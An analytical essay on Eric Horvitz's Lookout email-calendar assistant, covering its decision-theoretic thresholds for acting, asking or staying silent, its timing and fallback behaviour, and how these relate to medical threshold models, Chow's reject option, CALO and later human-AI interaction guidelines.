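The standard way to find utilities in decision analysis is to ask people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and Horvitz had used this method in medicine. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, another conference paper from 1991, describe Protos, an experimental program that recommended emergency treatments and had to decide how long to calculate before making a recommendation. To measure the harm of delay, they asked a decision maker to imagine a treatment that would either cure him at once or kill him instantly and painlessly. They then looked for the risk of death at which he would find this gamble just as good as ordinary treatment after a given delay. If he would accept a higher risk when the delay was longer, the difference in risk measured the harm of the extra delay.

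The same method works for calendars. In the example, a user who wants the calendar assigns a utility of 0.7 to being asked first. The best outcome in the table has a utility of 1.0 and the worst 0.1, so a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best and a one-third chance of the worst also has an expected utility of 0.7. The user would therefore be indifferent between always answering a question first and taking a one-in-three risk of an unwanted action in return for never having to answer. If that risk seems far too high, the utility of being asked should be set above 0.7.

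Protos normally used utilities stored for typical cases, but it could adjust them for the patient's age, heart rate or blood pressure when these were known. Rutledge, who had worked in emergency medicine, supplied the expert judgments himself. Lookout similarly has default utilities that can be adjusted, but Horvitz doesn't say whose judgments the defaults were based on.

### What it means to choose 0.9

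In the patent, one imagined user doesn't want Lookout to act unless the probability is over 90%, while another, who has come to trust it, is content with 70%. Rearranging the formula for the upper threshold, t, shows what each of them implies:

t / (1 − t) = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]

The right-hand side is how much worse an unwanted action is than an unwanted question, divided by the benefit of skipping a question when the user does want help. At 0.7 the ratio is 7 to 3, or about 2.3, and at 0.9 it is 9. Relative to the nuisance of confirming, the cautious user therefore treats an unwanted action as almost four times as bad as the trusting user does.

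One way to hold such a view is to keep the user's value for skipping the question at 0.3, as in the example, and raise the extra loss from an unwanted action from 0.7 to 2.7. A loss that large doesn't fit on a scale from 0 to 1, where even a utility of 0 for the unwanted action raises the threshold only to 0.73. One would have to let utilities fall below 0 and then rescale them all to between 0 and 1. This is legitimate because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves every choice unchanged. On the new scale, the unwanted action is at 0 and the other five outcomes lie between about 0.79 and 1.

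Another user might dislike unwanted actions no more than before but hardly mind questions. If u(D,G) is 0.92 instead of 0.7, skipping a question is worth only about 0.08, and the upper threshold is again 0.9. But the threshold between silence and asking drops to 0.28, so this user should also want more questions at the lower end. For the user who dreads unwanted actions, it stays at 0.4. When a message scores 0.3, Lookout should therefore ask the user who hardly minds questions and stay silent for the one who dreads unwanted actions. Someone who sets only the upper threshold hasn't specified which of these they want.

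People may also choose 0.9 for reasons unrelated to utilities. A later patent application, *Systems and methods for estimating and integrating measures of human cognitive load* (Horvitz, 2006), describes the cautious user as "suspicious of automatic action". Such a user may doubt the program's probabilities, perhaps rightly. If Lookout's probabilities were too high because half its training messages were relevant, a score of 0.9 could mean a true probability of 0.5. The same setting would then imply that, compared with being asked, the harm of an unwanted action is no greater than the benefit of a wanted one. Nobody can tell from the setting alone how much it reflects the user's dislike of mistakes and how much it reflects doubts about the classifier.

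### Can people state such numbers?

Horvitz and Rutledge begin their paper with an objection to this approach. They cite critics, including Herbert Simon and colleagues, who had considered decision theory inapplicable to general problem solving because it requires a utility and a probability for every outcome. The objection about utilities is easy to sympathise with, because few people could say whether a needless question about lunch deserves 0.8 or 0.7. In the example, that difference, together with an equal difference for wanted questions, determines whether Lookout should ever ask.

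In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 article for AI researchers, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz accept that judgments of this kind are subjective and that people's unaided judgments under uncertainty show consistent biases. They see these biases as a reason to use decision theory. Since someone has to judge which decision is best anyway, they propose breaking that judgment into simpler ones about how likely events are and how much each outcome matters, then combining them mathematically. They also report that practising analysts find the numbers less useful than the understanding people gain from seeing which assumptions matter most.

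An assistant like Lookout has no neutral way to decide when to help. A program that asks about every message has a lower threshold of 0 and an upper threshold of 1. A program that opens the calendar whenever it finds the word "lunch" also makes a trade between missed and unwanted help, though its designer hasn't written it down.

Henrion and colleagues describe two supporting studies. In one, a decision analysis of diseased apple trees concluded that a fungicide was barely worth using in one case. This contradicted the expert's intuition, but he changed his mind after going through the analysis. In the other, motorcycle mechanics estimated how likely each part of a faulty engine was to have failed and how long it would take to test. The analysts ordered the tests by the ratio of testing time to probability of failure, lowest first. In a simulation, this order took about 20% less time than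 the sequences the mechanics suggested, and it remained faster even when the estimates contained substantial errors.

The mechanics had an easier job than Lookout's users because they could measure testing time with a watch and already knew a good deal about it, whereas the annoyance of an unwanted window has no natural unit. Lookout's users also had to work from a settings box, without an analyst to talk to as the orchard expert had. Robustness in one problem doesn't guarantee robustness in another. Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes in how quickly delay reduced a utility sometimes changed which treatment Protos recommended.

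Setting a threshold slightly wrong does little harm, because the two options on either side of it are almost equally good near that point. In the worked example, the expected utility of acting minus that of asking is p − 0.7. If the user's true threshold is 0.7 but the setting is 0.8, Lookout asks when it should act on messages with p between 0.7 and 0.8, and it loses at most 0.1 in expected utility on each. Other messages are unaffected. Larger errors affect more messages and lose more utility on each.

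The objection is therefore stronger against asking people for six utilities than against the rule itself. A user who has just closed two unwanted windows can raise a threshold without knowing what ratio of losses it implies, and can lower it again if Lookout then does too little. Most people would probably have set it this way. Horvitz reports no study of whether Lookout's users could choose utilities or thresholds that suited them.

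### Treat, test or withhold

Long before Lookout, *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) described a rule with two thresholds for physicians. It applies when a patient may have a disease and the physician can treat it, withhold treatment, or order a test first. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the physician should withhold treatment. If it is above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Between the two, the physician should test and base the decision on the result.

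The correspondence with Lookout is close. The disease takes the place of the user's goal, treatment the place of opening the calendar, and the test that of the question. But a medical test can be wrong, and it may harm the patient, so Pauker and Kassirer calculate the thresholds from the test's reliability and risks as well as from the benefits and risks of treatment. In Lookout's notation, if a test detects a share s of those who have the disease, gives a false alarm for a share f of those who don't, and itself costs k, then

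u(D,G) = s u(A,G) + (1 − s) u(¬A,G) − k

u(D,¬G) = f u(A,¬G) + (1 − f) u(¬A,¬G) − k

Heckerman and colleagues use the same averages, before subtracting the cost, in working out how much a piece of evidence is worth.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that treating a sick patient gains 9 units and treating a healthy one loses 1. Without a test, the physician should treat if the probability of illness is above 1/10. If a test is available that finds 90% of cases, gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients, and does harm worth 0.1 units, the physician should withhold treatment below about 4%, test between 4% and 41%, and treat without testing above 41%. These thresholds are far lower than Lookout's because the treatment does much more good than harm, whereas in the calendar example an unwanted action does more harm than a wanted one does good.

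The medical version also brings out a risk hidden in the two dialog utilities, that Lookout's speech recognition could mishear an answer. Suppose the utilities of 0.7 and 0.8 assume that it always hears correctly, but it actually mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, 5% of the time. The formulas then give 0.67 for a wanted question and about 0.76 for an unwanted one, and the range in which asking is best narrows by almost two-fifths, from 0.40–0.70 to about 0.48–0.66.

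In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan criticises the two-threshold model for assuming that a test has a fixed reliability. Many tests produce a number, and someone has to choose the cutoff for a positive result. The best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan shows that ignoring this makes tests look less useful than they are, so physicians who follow the model order too few. A plain yes or no to Lookout's question doesn't require choosing a cutoff, but a hesitant spoken answer might.

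Thresholds were attractive in medicine partly for practical reasons. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* explains that formal decision models were often too complicated and slow for clinical use, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's method only required physicians to estimate the probability of disease and compare it with a number worked out in advance. Horvitz recommends thresholds for the same reason, since a program that has them doesn't need to calculate expected utilities for every message.

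Horvitz brought the rule to Lookout from medical decision-making, and may have owed part of it, directly or through colleagues, to Pauker and Kassirer. The link to his own medical research is much better documented. Horvitz and Rutledge had already drawn the graph of two lines crossing at p*, with treating and not treating a patient where the CHI paper has action and inaction. Horvitz doesn't cite Pauker and Kassirer's paper in the CHI paper or in either of the two from 1991. He knew other work by both men, though, because Horvitz and Rutledge cite two articles that Pauker co-wrote, and Heckerman and colleagues cite one by Kassirer and others on kidney failure.

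### Chow's reject option

Pattern recognition has a related rule. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow considered a program that either assigns a pattern, such as a printed character, to one of several classes or rejects it, which usually means leaving it to a person. Chow showed that the best policy is to accept the most probable class if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise to reject the pattern. The threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error.

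Two-class classification with a reject option is a special case of Lookout's rule. If every correct classification has a utility of 1, every error 0, and every rejection r, whichever class is correct, the formulas give thresholds of 1 − r and r. With r at 0.8, the program chooses the first class when its probability is above 0.8, the second when that probability is below 0.2, and rejects in between. If r is 0.5 or less, the program should never reject, because the more likely class is right at least half the time.

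Chow's thresholds are symmetrical because his costs are. Lookout's needn't be, because missing an invitation and opening an unwanted calendar have different costs, and because a question may be more or less annoying to a user who wants help than to one who doesn't. Horvitz's CHI paper doesn't cite Chow, and there is no evidence that Horvitz had the reject option in mind.

Chow's rule is more general in that it works for any number of classes, such as the letters of an alphabet. It can do so because it treats all errors alike and needs only the probability of the most likely class. When some errors are worse than others, a single threshold probability isn't enough for several classes, and Heckerman and colleagues warn that their formula for p* doesn't extend to problems with more than two hypotheses or decisions. They suggest merging hypotheses where possible, for example by asking only whether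 a disease is benign or malignant, but admit that this ignores some of what the decision maker cares about. Lookout merges hypotheses in this way when it treats scheduling something and seeing the calendar as a single goal. A message may score 0.8 because the user will almost certainly want to look at next week and almost certainly won't want a new appointment, but Lookout can't determine from the probability alone which of the two to offer.

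## How Lookout asked, timed its help and did less when unsure

Lookout had to search the message for a date and time to choose between offering an appointment and offering only a view of the calendar, because the goal probability wasn't enough to decide this. It could offer an appointment if it found both, and otherwise it could still show the part of the calendar that the message seemed to concern. How the offer reached the user depended on the mode they had chosen.

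### The three modes

In manual mode, Lookout acted only when the user clicked its icon. Horvitz writes in the CHI paper that resting the pointer on the icon showed a summary of what Lookout would do with the open message. Clicking it opened a menu from which the user could schedule or organise a meeting, or have Lookout work from text on the clipboard instead of the message. Horvitz and Jacobs add in their scheduling patent that the menu can leave out options that don't fit. For example, if the program can't find a precise time, the menu contains "show calendar" instead of "schedule appointment".

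A user who clicks evidently wants help, so the goal probability no longer matters, but Lookout may still have picked the wrong date. The summary let users catch that mistake before any window opened.

In the basic automated mode, Lookout stepped in by itself and put any questions in ordinary dialog boxes. Horvitz doesn't reproduce these boxes or give their wording.

The third mode added the animated character. When Lookout acted without asking, the character appeared and said it had prepared a calendar view or a tentative appointment, and Lookout then displayed the result. When the character asked first, Lookout listened for an answer without the user having to press a key. A text balloon could also show the character's words. If the user agreed, Lookout created the appointment, and the character read out the details and then vanished, leaving the form on the screen.

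The same question can burden the user more in one mode than in another. Saying "sure" takes less effort than reaching for the mouse, but a voice from the computer can disturb a phone call or the person at the next desk. The two utilities for asking should therefore depend on the mode, though Horvitz doesn't say whether Lookout's defaults did.

### How the character put its question

The character asked about either the calendar or an appointment, depending on what Lookout had found in the message. Horvitz describes the search for a date as a second phase that follows the decision to help, but Lookout presumably did at least part of that search before asking, since the choice of question depended on it.

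The goal probability could also affect the character's manner. In one version Horvitz and Jacobs describe, the character is "more humble and deferring" when the probability is only just above a threshold, and more confident when it is well above. They give no sample sentences. If the thresholds were 0.4 for asking and 0.7 for acting, the character would ask hesitantly at 0.42 and more firmly at 0.65. At 0.72 it would act without asking, but announce the result modestly.

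The tone of a question gives the user some idea of how confident Lookout is that they want help, which the decision to ask does not show by itself. Lookout asks when the probability that the user wants help is 0.42 and also when it is 0.65, but the question is unwanted more than half the time in the first case and only about a third of the time in the second. The user can tell from a hesitant tone that "no" is a likely answer, which may make the question easier to dismiss.

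However, the character's tone is appropriate only if the probability behind it is accurate. If Lookout's balanced training set made its probabilities too high, the character would sound sure of itself but often be wrong, which would probably annoy people more than a mistake expressed tentatively.

### Yes, no and no answer

Users could accept an offer with phrases such as "yes", "yeah", "sure" or "do it". They could refuse with "no", "not now", "nah" or "go away", or by closing the message. After a refusal, the character nodded to acknowledge it and disappeared at once.

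An always-open microphone also picks up speech meant for other people. If the user turns to a colleague and says "shall we go?", a recogniser that has to match every sound to a known phrase might return "go away". According to Microsoft's page for the paper, Lookout used the recogniser's confidence to identify words outside its vocabulary. The character also had gestures to show that the system was confused.

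Mishearing was serious enough to lead to a separate project. *DeepListener* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) describes a system first applied to Lookout's spoken commands. It considers how bad a recognition error would be when deciding whether to ask for clarification, and it combines evidence from everything the user has said during the exchange.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability that the user wants the calendar is 0.6 before the character speaks. The recogniser then hears something like "yeah", which is four times as likely if the user is accepting as if the user is refusing. The odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 0.86. If opening the wrong window would be disruptive, the system might ask again. A second, equally clear "yeah" would raise the odds to 24 and the probability to 0.96. This assumes that the two recognition results are independent, which they wouldn't be if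 the same background noise had distorted both. Horvitz and Paek presented this work the year after the CHI paper, so the version of Lookout in that paper probably handled answers more simply.

Often the user didn't answer. The character then waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if the user made a thinking noise such as "hmmm" or "uh". Horvitz wanted Lookout to resemble a courteous butler, who makes occasional suggestions but notices when someone is too busy to reply.

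The length of the wait also depended on the goal probability. Horvitz gives no formula, and he doesn't even say that a higher probability meant a longer wait, though that is the natural reading. It would make sense because silence is itself evidence. Suppose that 80% of users who want the calendar answer within five seconds, but only 40% of those who don't want it bother to say no. After five seconds without an answer, a goal probability of 0.6 becomes

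(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.33

If the starting probability is 0.69, the same silence lowers it only to 0.43. A program that withdrew its question once the probability fell below 0.4 would therefore have withdrawn it within five seconds for the first message, but would still be waiting for an answer on the second.

Lookout treated the lack of an answer as a no. In the patent, if the program seeks approval and doesn't get it, it takes no scheduling action. This is a safe default for an assistant that fills in appointment forms, because a user who wanted help but was on the phone loses only some convenience and can click the icon later.

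### Working out the date

To turn a phrase like "tomorrow" into a date, Lookout first established the date the sender wrote the message, which Horvitz calls the *anchor date*. If someone wrote "tomorrow" yesterday, the meeting is today. The patent also allows the date of receipt as an anchor, but Horvitz and Jacobs prefer the date of writing because the sender chose the words on that day.

Lookout then compared the text with common ways of writing about time. Some phrases refer to a stretch of days, such as "later in the week", "within a couple of weeks" or "in May". "Sometime tomorrow" gives a day but no hour. Words like "morning" and "evening" give a rough time of day, and so do mentions of meals, such as "at breakfast", "grab lunch" or "meet for dinner".

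In the patent, the program fills the remaining gaps from a table of defaults, which gives usual times for lunch, dinner and the parts of the day. The table also helps the program choose between a.m. and p.m. when the writer specifies neither. For example, "Looking forward to seeing you at 2 on Thursday" almost certainly means 2 p.m. The program interprets "next Tuesday" according to the day the sender wrote it, since people use the phrase differently on a Monday and on a Friday.

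Suppose Bob sends his lunch invitation on a Monday. With that Monday as the anchor date, "Thursday" means three days later, and "lunch" suggests noon. In Horvitz and Jacobs's patent on learning, the program also checks the calendar. If the user already has a meeting at noon, the program looks for a reasonable lunch hour just before or after it.

The scheduling patent also has the program contact the sender about scheduling conflicts. It could tell Bob that the user is busy at noon and suggest another time. That would be a much bolder step than filling in a form, because Bob would receive the message before the user could correct it. The CHI paper doesn't mention this feature, and the prototype may never have had it.

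An email often contains earlier messages below the new one, and the date may be in any of them. The patent suggests looking first in the original message, then in the subject line of the current one, and then in its body. But if Bob wrote "tomorrow" on Monday and someone else replied on Wednesday, the program should still take it to mean Tuesday. Horvitz and Jacobs don't explain how it would choose which message's date to count from.

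The anchor date can also show that help is no longer useful. In one of the patent's examples, someone writes on Wednesday about "getting together tomorrow", but the user doesn't read the message until Friday. The program calculates that the meeting was on Thursday and suppresses the scheduling help. The classifier alone could easily miss this because the text is the same on both days. It might well give the text a goal probability of 0.8, so the date check has to override the classifier.

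This rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, a user who finds on Friday that they have missed a meeting may want the calendar right away to propose a new time. They can still click the icon, and an assistant that offered appointments in the past would be wrong far more often.

### From a time slot to a day, a week or a month

Lookout couldn't always find an exact time, and Horvitz didn't want it to guess one. It first tried to identify a date and time. If it couldn't, it opened the calendar to the day, week or month that best fitted the text, and the user could move around from there and make the appointment by hand. According to the patent, if the program couldn't narrow down the date at all, it showed the current day or week.

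There are two reasons for this graceful degradation. Sometimes the sender is vague. If Bob writes "let's meet next week", he hasn't chosen a day, so the week view is the right response. Sometimes the sender is precise, but the program can't reliably identify the date he meant. If a message mentions both the 14th and the 16th, the program may be unable to determine which is the meeting and which is the agenda deadline. A week view that includes both dates avoids the choice.

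In the second case, expected utility can justify doing less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lookout's best guess at a time slot has a 0.5 probability of being right, its best guess at a day 0.85, and its best guess at a week 0.98. A more precise answer saves the user more work, so a correct slot is worth 1, a correct day 0.7 and a correct week 0.4. A wrong answer is worth 0.

| View | Probability of being right | Utility if right | Expected utility |
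| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time slot | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Day | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Week | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

The day view has the highest expected utility, about 0.60, even though the slot would save the most work and the week is the safest guess. Lookout should fill in the exact time only if the slot's probability is at least 0.6.

The result depends on treating every wrong guess as worthless. Horvitz points out that a wrong guess usually leaves the user at roughly the right place in the calendar. In the example, the probability that the slot is wrong but on the right day is 0.35. If such a near miss is worth 0.3, the slot's expected utility rises by about 0.1, to 0.605, slightly above the day view's. But a user may overlook a wrong time on a neatly completed form and save it. A near miss could then have negative value, and the day view would be clearly better.

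Neither Horvitz in the CHI paper nor Horvitz and Jacobs in the patents claim that Lookout made this calculation. In the scheduling patent, the program takes the most precise action it can be sure of "to a predetermined degree of confidence". If the required confidence is 0.8, this rule also gives the day in the example, since 0.85 is high enough and 0.5 is not. If it is 0.9, the rule gives the week.

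A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for how much more useful a precise answer is. Suppose the program has a 0.75 probability of being right about the slot, 0.80 about the day and 0.98 about the week. Under a rule that requires 0.8 confidence, it shows the day, which has an expected utility of 0.56. Showing the slot has an expected utility of 0.75, because when the program has the right day, it usually has the right time too. The rule gives up a good deal of help to avoid a small additional risk of being wrong.

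The prototype may not have used probabilities for dates. In another passage of the patent, the program treats whatever the text analysis returns as the most precise answer it can give with confidence. If the analysis found a day and a time, Lookout would fill in the form, and if it found only a day, it would show that day. This fits the CHI paper, in which Lookout falls back when it "cannot identify" a date and time. This method would handle vague messages well, but if the program misunderstood a precise message, it would give a precise wrong answer.

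The published accounts also keep the choice of view separate from the decision to help, although the two affect each other. In the worked example for the thresholds, a wanted action has a utility of 1.0 and a wanted question 0.7. If Lookout can show only a week, both might fall by 0.15, because the user gets a less helpful view either way. The threshold between asking and acting stays at 0.7 because both options lose the same amount, but the threshold between silence and asking rises from 0.4 to 0.57. Lookout should therefore interrupt with a question less readily when it can offer only a vague view.

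### Waiting until the user has read the message

Lookout could classify a message almost as soon as the user opened it, but a question at that moment would interrupt the reading, and the user might not yet know whether there was anything to schedule. If Lookout waited too long, the user would already have opened the calendar by hand. This problem is part of wider research on how much interruptions disrupt people, which Horvitz and his colleagues pursued in several other projects.

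To find a suitable delay, Horvitz had the software log how long people using Lookout manually took to call for the scheduling service after opening a message, along with the message's size. The patent on learning suggests counting only the bytes of new text, so that a one-line reply at the top of a long exchange counts as short. It also lists the number of dates and times in the message and the position of the first one. The position could matter because a reader who finds the date in the opening line may not need to read the rest.

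People waited longer with longer messages, but not in proportion to the length. Horvitz found that an S-shaped curve fitted the relationship fairly well. The delay changes little among very short messages, climbs through the middle range and levels off for long ones. He doesn't print the equation, but a common form is

t = t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) / (1 + exp(−k(L − m)))

Here L is the length of the message, t₀ and t₁ are the shortest and longest delays, m is the length at which the delay is halfway between them, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 2 and 8 seconds for the delays, 1,000 bytes for m and 0.004 for k, Lookout would wait 2.7 seconds for a message of 500 bytes, 5 seconds for 1,000 bytes, 7.3 seconds for 1,500 and 8 seconds for 2,500.

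Horvitz's graph suggests that users weren't reading these messages in full. It covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes, but its delay axis stops at 10 seconds. A message of 2,000 bytes contains more than 300 words, which take over a minute to read at an ordinary speed. The users presumably skimmed for the proposal and then called Lookout. Skimming would also explain why the curve levels off, since a long message doesn't take much more time to skim. The patent describes the delay as the time a user needs to finish reading, but the data better fit the time needed to find the important part.

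Lookout came with a default timing model based on these studies. Users could replace it with a fixed delay or have Lookout fit a model to their habits. To do this, Lookout collected cases while the user worked with it in manual mode, then fitted a *piecewise linear* function, a line made up of straight segments. For one user, the delay might be 2 seconds for messages up to 500 bytes, rise steadily to 8 seconds at 1,500 bytes, and stay at 8 seconds for longer messages. This function has nearly the same shape as the S-curve, but its segments can follow an individual's habits more freely.

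A regression on past delays predicts how long a user typically takes before asking for help. If Lookout waits that long, the user will already have clicked in about half the cases, and the automated offer will come too late to save the click. A shorter delay would save more clicks but interrupt more people who were still reading. The best delay depends on how much a saved click matters compared with an interruption, which the logs don't show.

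Horvitz mentions that letting the utilities change with time could account for both drawbacks. An unwanted window would have a very low utility one second after the user opens a long message and a higher one after eight seconds. The threshold for acting would start high and fall as the user read. A simpler alternative is to calculate the delay separately and hold back the service until it has passed, which appears to be how the published version of Lookout worked.

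Horvitz extended the idea of waiting in two patent applications. *Waiting prior to engaging in action for enhancement of automated service*, filed the same month as the CHI conference, keeps the delay between a minimum and a maximum. It also allows the program to set the delay from a model of the user's goals or attention instead of the length of the text. His later application on cognitive load applies the delay to anything a person needs time to understand, including animated diagrams. The delay then depends on how complex the material is, how familiar the person is with it, and how busy they are.

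The evidence for Lookout's timing model is thin. Horvitz collected data from "several users" and plotted a sample from only one. He doesn't report how many messages the study covered, how closely the curve fitted the data, or how much the users differed. He also doesn't compare the S-curve with a straight line or a fixed delay, such as five seconds, either of which might have worked almost as well.

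The logs also show only how long people took to call for help themselves, including the time spent moving the mouse to the icon. Horvitz interprets this as the time people prefer to have before accepting an automated offer. The two are probably related, but someone who chooses to click after six seconds may still dislike a talking character that appears after six seconds. Testing this would require letting Lookout interrupt people after different delays and recording how they responded.

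Neither the CHI paper nor the patents report such an experiment or any other controlled evaluation of Lookout. The statement on Microsoft's page that the system identified the best time to intervene is part of a description of the television commercial. To support his claim that Lookout saved effort, Horvitz compares the steps of making an entry by hand with the single interaction, or none, that Lookout required. This comparison leaves out the time users spent correcting wrong dates, closing unwanted windows and answering questions about messages that needed no appointment.

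## The twelve design principles and what later designers did with them

Horvitz lists twelve principles near the start of the CHI paper. Lookout's probabilities, questions, delays and vaguer calendar views illustrate them. The table keeps his numbering but groups the principles by what they govern.

| What it governs | Principle | Lookout feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether help is worth giving | 1. Automate only where this gives users real value over doing the job by hand | Finding the date and filling in the form |
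| Deciding under uncertainty | 2. Allow for uncertainty about what the user wants | The goal probability |
| | 4. Choose actions by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties | The expected-utility rule |
| | 5. Ask users to settle important doubts, but count the cost of a needless question | Questions between the two thresholds |
| | 8. Be less precise when unsure, and prefer doing less correctly | A day, week or month view |
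| Timing | 3. Consider what the user is attending to, and whether help should wait | A delay based on message length |
| Recovery from wrong guesses | 6. Let users start and stop the service directly | The icon, and refusals such as "go away" |
| | 7. Keep the cost of wrong guesses low | Questions that time out |
| | 9. Let users complete or correct the result | A form the user edits before saving |
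| Manners | 10. Behave as people would expect of a considerate assistant | The nod and the apologetic gesture |
| Memory and learning | 11. Remember recent interactions, so that users can refer back to them | None described |
| | 12. Keep learning by observing the user | Saved messages and retraining |

Horvitz doesn't go through the list again when he describes the system, so some of these pairings are interpretations. He describes no feature for the eleventh principle, which was that people should be able to refer naturally to what they and the system had just done. For instance, after adding lunch with Bob to the calendar, a user might open a message from Carol and say "put her right after that". Lookout kept old messages only to train its models, and the spoken replies Horvitz lists all mean yes or no.

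### What follows from the expected-utility rule

The fourth principle is the expected-utility rule in words, and applying it requires the estimate of the user's goals from the second principle. Asking the user and giving a less precise answer are further options that can be compared by expected utility. The rule also produces good timing if the utilities change with the time since the user opened the message.

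The demand for real value also follows from the formula p* = C/(C + B), where B is the benefit of acting for a user who wants the calendar. If Lookout's form saves no effort compared with making the entry by hand, B is 0 and the threshold p* is 1, so no uncertain guess can justify acting. But the rule doesn't help designers find a service worth automating.

The principles about recovery are different because designers apply them by improving the utilities, which the rule takes as given. In the earlier worked example, an unwanted action had a utility of 0.1. If making the window easy to close raises that to 0.5, the expected utility of acting at a goal probability of 0.8 increases from 0.82 to 0.90. Designers can use the rule to calculate this gain, but they have to come up with the better window themselves.

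Less obviously, making Lookout easy to start by hand reduces how often it should ask. If users can get the same form by clicking an icon once, those who want the calendar lose less when Lookout stays silent. Suppose the utility of silence for these users rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The threshold between silence and asking then rises from 0.40 to 0.67, while the one between asking and acting stays at 0.70, so there are hardly any messages that Lookout should ask about.

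Courtesy and shared memory are matters of design judgment. Bad manners would lower the utility of asking, but the mathematics doesn't imply that a character should nod before it disappears. Learning involves both mathematics and design judgment. More accurate probabilities lead to better choices, but designers still have to decide what the program may observe and how quickly its behaviour should change.

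### A conflict between learning and tact

The twelfth principle calls for continued learning, and the fifth warns against bothering people needlessly. The two conflict when Lookout has wrongly learned from a user's habits to stay silent, because it then estimates that the user would not want most of the questions that could correct the mistake.

Suppose Lookout gives a certain kind of message a goal probability of 0.3. With the utilities from the worked example, silence has an expected utility of 0.82 and asking has 0.77, which is 0.05 less. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that this user really wants help with 90% of such messages. In that case, acting would have an expected utility 0.45 higher than silence on each of them.

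Asking about five messages lowers utility by 0.25 in total. If five answers are enough to find out what the user wants, and 20 more such messages will follow, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 × 0.45 = 0.9, so the questions are worth asking. If only three more will follow, the gain is 0.135, and Lookout should stay silent.

A designer could therefore allow a few extra questions soon after installation, when most of the user's mail is still to come, and stop once the answers are clear. Lookout should wait until the user has finished reading before it asks, and the user should be able to switch the questions off. The calculation leaves out the risk that users will abandon an annoying assistant, which new users are probably the quickest to do. If many would give up after the third question, the designer should allow fewer or explain in advance why Lookout is asking.

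### Horvitz's reflections and the CALO assistant

Most of the twelve principles concern a single offer of help, but Horvitz later looked at longer collaborations. His technical report *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2006) describes research in the area as "still in its infancy". The version published in *AI Magazine* the next year (Horvitz, 2007) presents *grounding* as the core challenge. Psychologists use this term for how people reach a mutual understanding of what they are doing together. They have to agree on the situation, the goal, and what each of them will contribute and when.

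Lookout's question leaves much of this open. A user who says yes to an appointment with Bob may assume that Lookout will also reply to Bob, when it only fills in a form. Bob then never gets an answer, even though Lookout correctly inferred that the user wanted an appointment. A more accurate goal probability wouldn't have prevented this, because the user misunderstood which tasks Lookout would do.

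Such misunderstandings become more likely when an assistant handles many kinds of work. CALO, the Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes, was a five-year project to build an assistant for office workers. In its task-management software, users mainly chose which jobs to delegate, and the assistant carried them out, asking for missing information and confirmation of important decisions. The designers wanted it to follow explicit directions, adapt to its user's preferences and accept new procedures. They also wanted it to explain what it was doing and why, a goal that Horvitz's twelve principles don't mention.

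The assistant could also speak up without being asked. If a user told it to register her for a conference but her travel budget was too small, it would say so and suggest applying for a grant or postponing an equipment purchase.

In *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management*, Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues (2012) describe a general framework for this kind of help. They had presented the assistant in 2009, using Horvitz's image of a courteous butler. Their design adds a layer of reasoning that identifies potentially helpful actions and decides when it is appropriate to take them. It relies on a theory of what users want and a model of what is helpful, which the program stores as *assistance patterns*. These are ready-made rules that it checks against its beliefs about the user's activities and the state of the world. In an invented example, the assistant offers to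 collect the sales figures if the user has a report due tomorrow and hasn't yet opened them.

Much like patterns, Lookout's thresholds are set in advance, but they are easier to adjust than a pattern that doesn't record the trade-offs behind it. If a user becomes busier, Lookout can recalculate its thresholds from the new utilities, whereas someone would have to rewrite the pattern. Patterns are more practical when there are many services, because Lookout's method needs six utilities for each one.

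Some parts of CALO's task software did use probabilities. One component estimated how likely a task was to succeed and raised an alert when the estimate fell below a threshold. Another could ask the user whether she would finish a task on time, and reassign it if she said no or didn't answer soon enough. Lookout took silence as a refusal, but in CALO a missed deadline could hold up a team.

Yorke-Smith and colleagues offer an implementation in a desktop assistant as evidence for their framework. This shows that the design can run, but it would take a trial with users to learn whether people welcomed its offers, and the article's abstract doesn't mention one. An earlier version of the task software changed real calendars and sent real email, but its purchases and conference registrations were simulated, so some of the costliest mistakes an assistant could make had no consequences.

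### Microsoft's guidelines of 2019

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), from a group at Microsoft and the University of Washington, proposed 18 guidelines for products that use AI. It appeared at CHI twenty years after Horvitz's paper did. Horvitz was a co-author, so the overlap with his principles isn't independent confirmation of them.

They began with 168 recommendations from industry, recent articles and academic research. Three members of the team sorted these into 35 concepts and removed any that were too narrow, not specific to AI, or too vague, such as "build trust", which left 20. Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for examples of the guidelines in products of their choice, covering 13 products in all, and the group merged, split or dropped guidelines until it had 18.

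Next, 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners tested the list on 20 popular products, including email programs, voice assistants and navigation apps. Each received one feature of one product, such as an email program's filter for important messages, and looked for places where it followed or violated each guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, Amershi and colleagues had 785 responses:

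| Judgment | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Product follows the guideline | 313 |
| Product violates it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| Guideline doesn't apply | 106 |

The participants often confused one guideline with another, so the team reworded nine of them and showed both versions to 11 experts. The experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. Five experts still found it hard to distinguish "make clear what the system can do" from "make clear how well the system can do what it can do".

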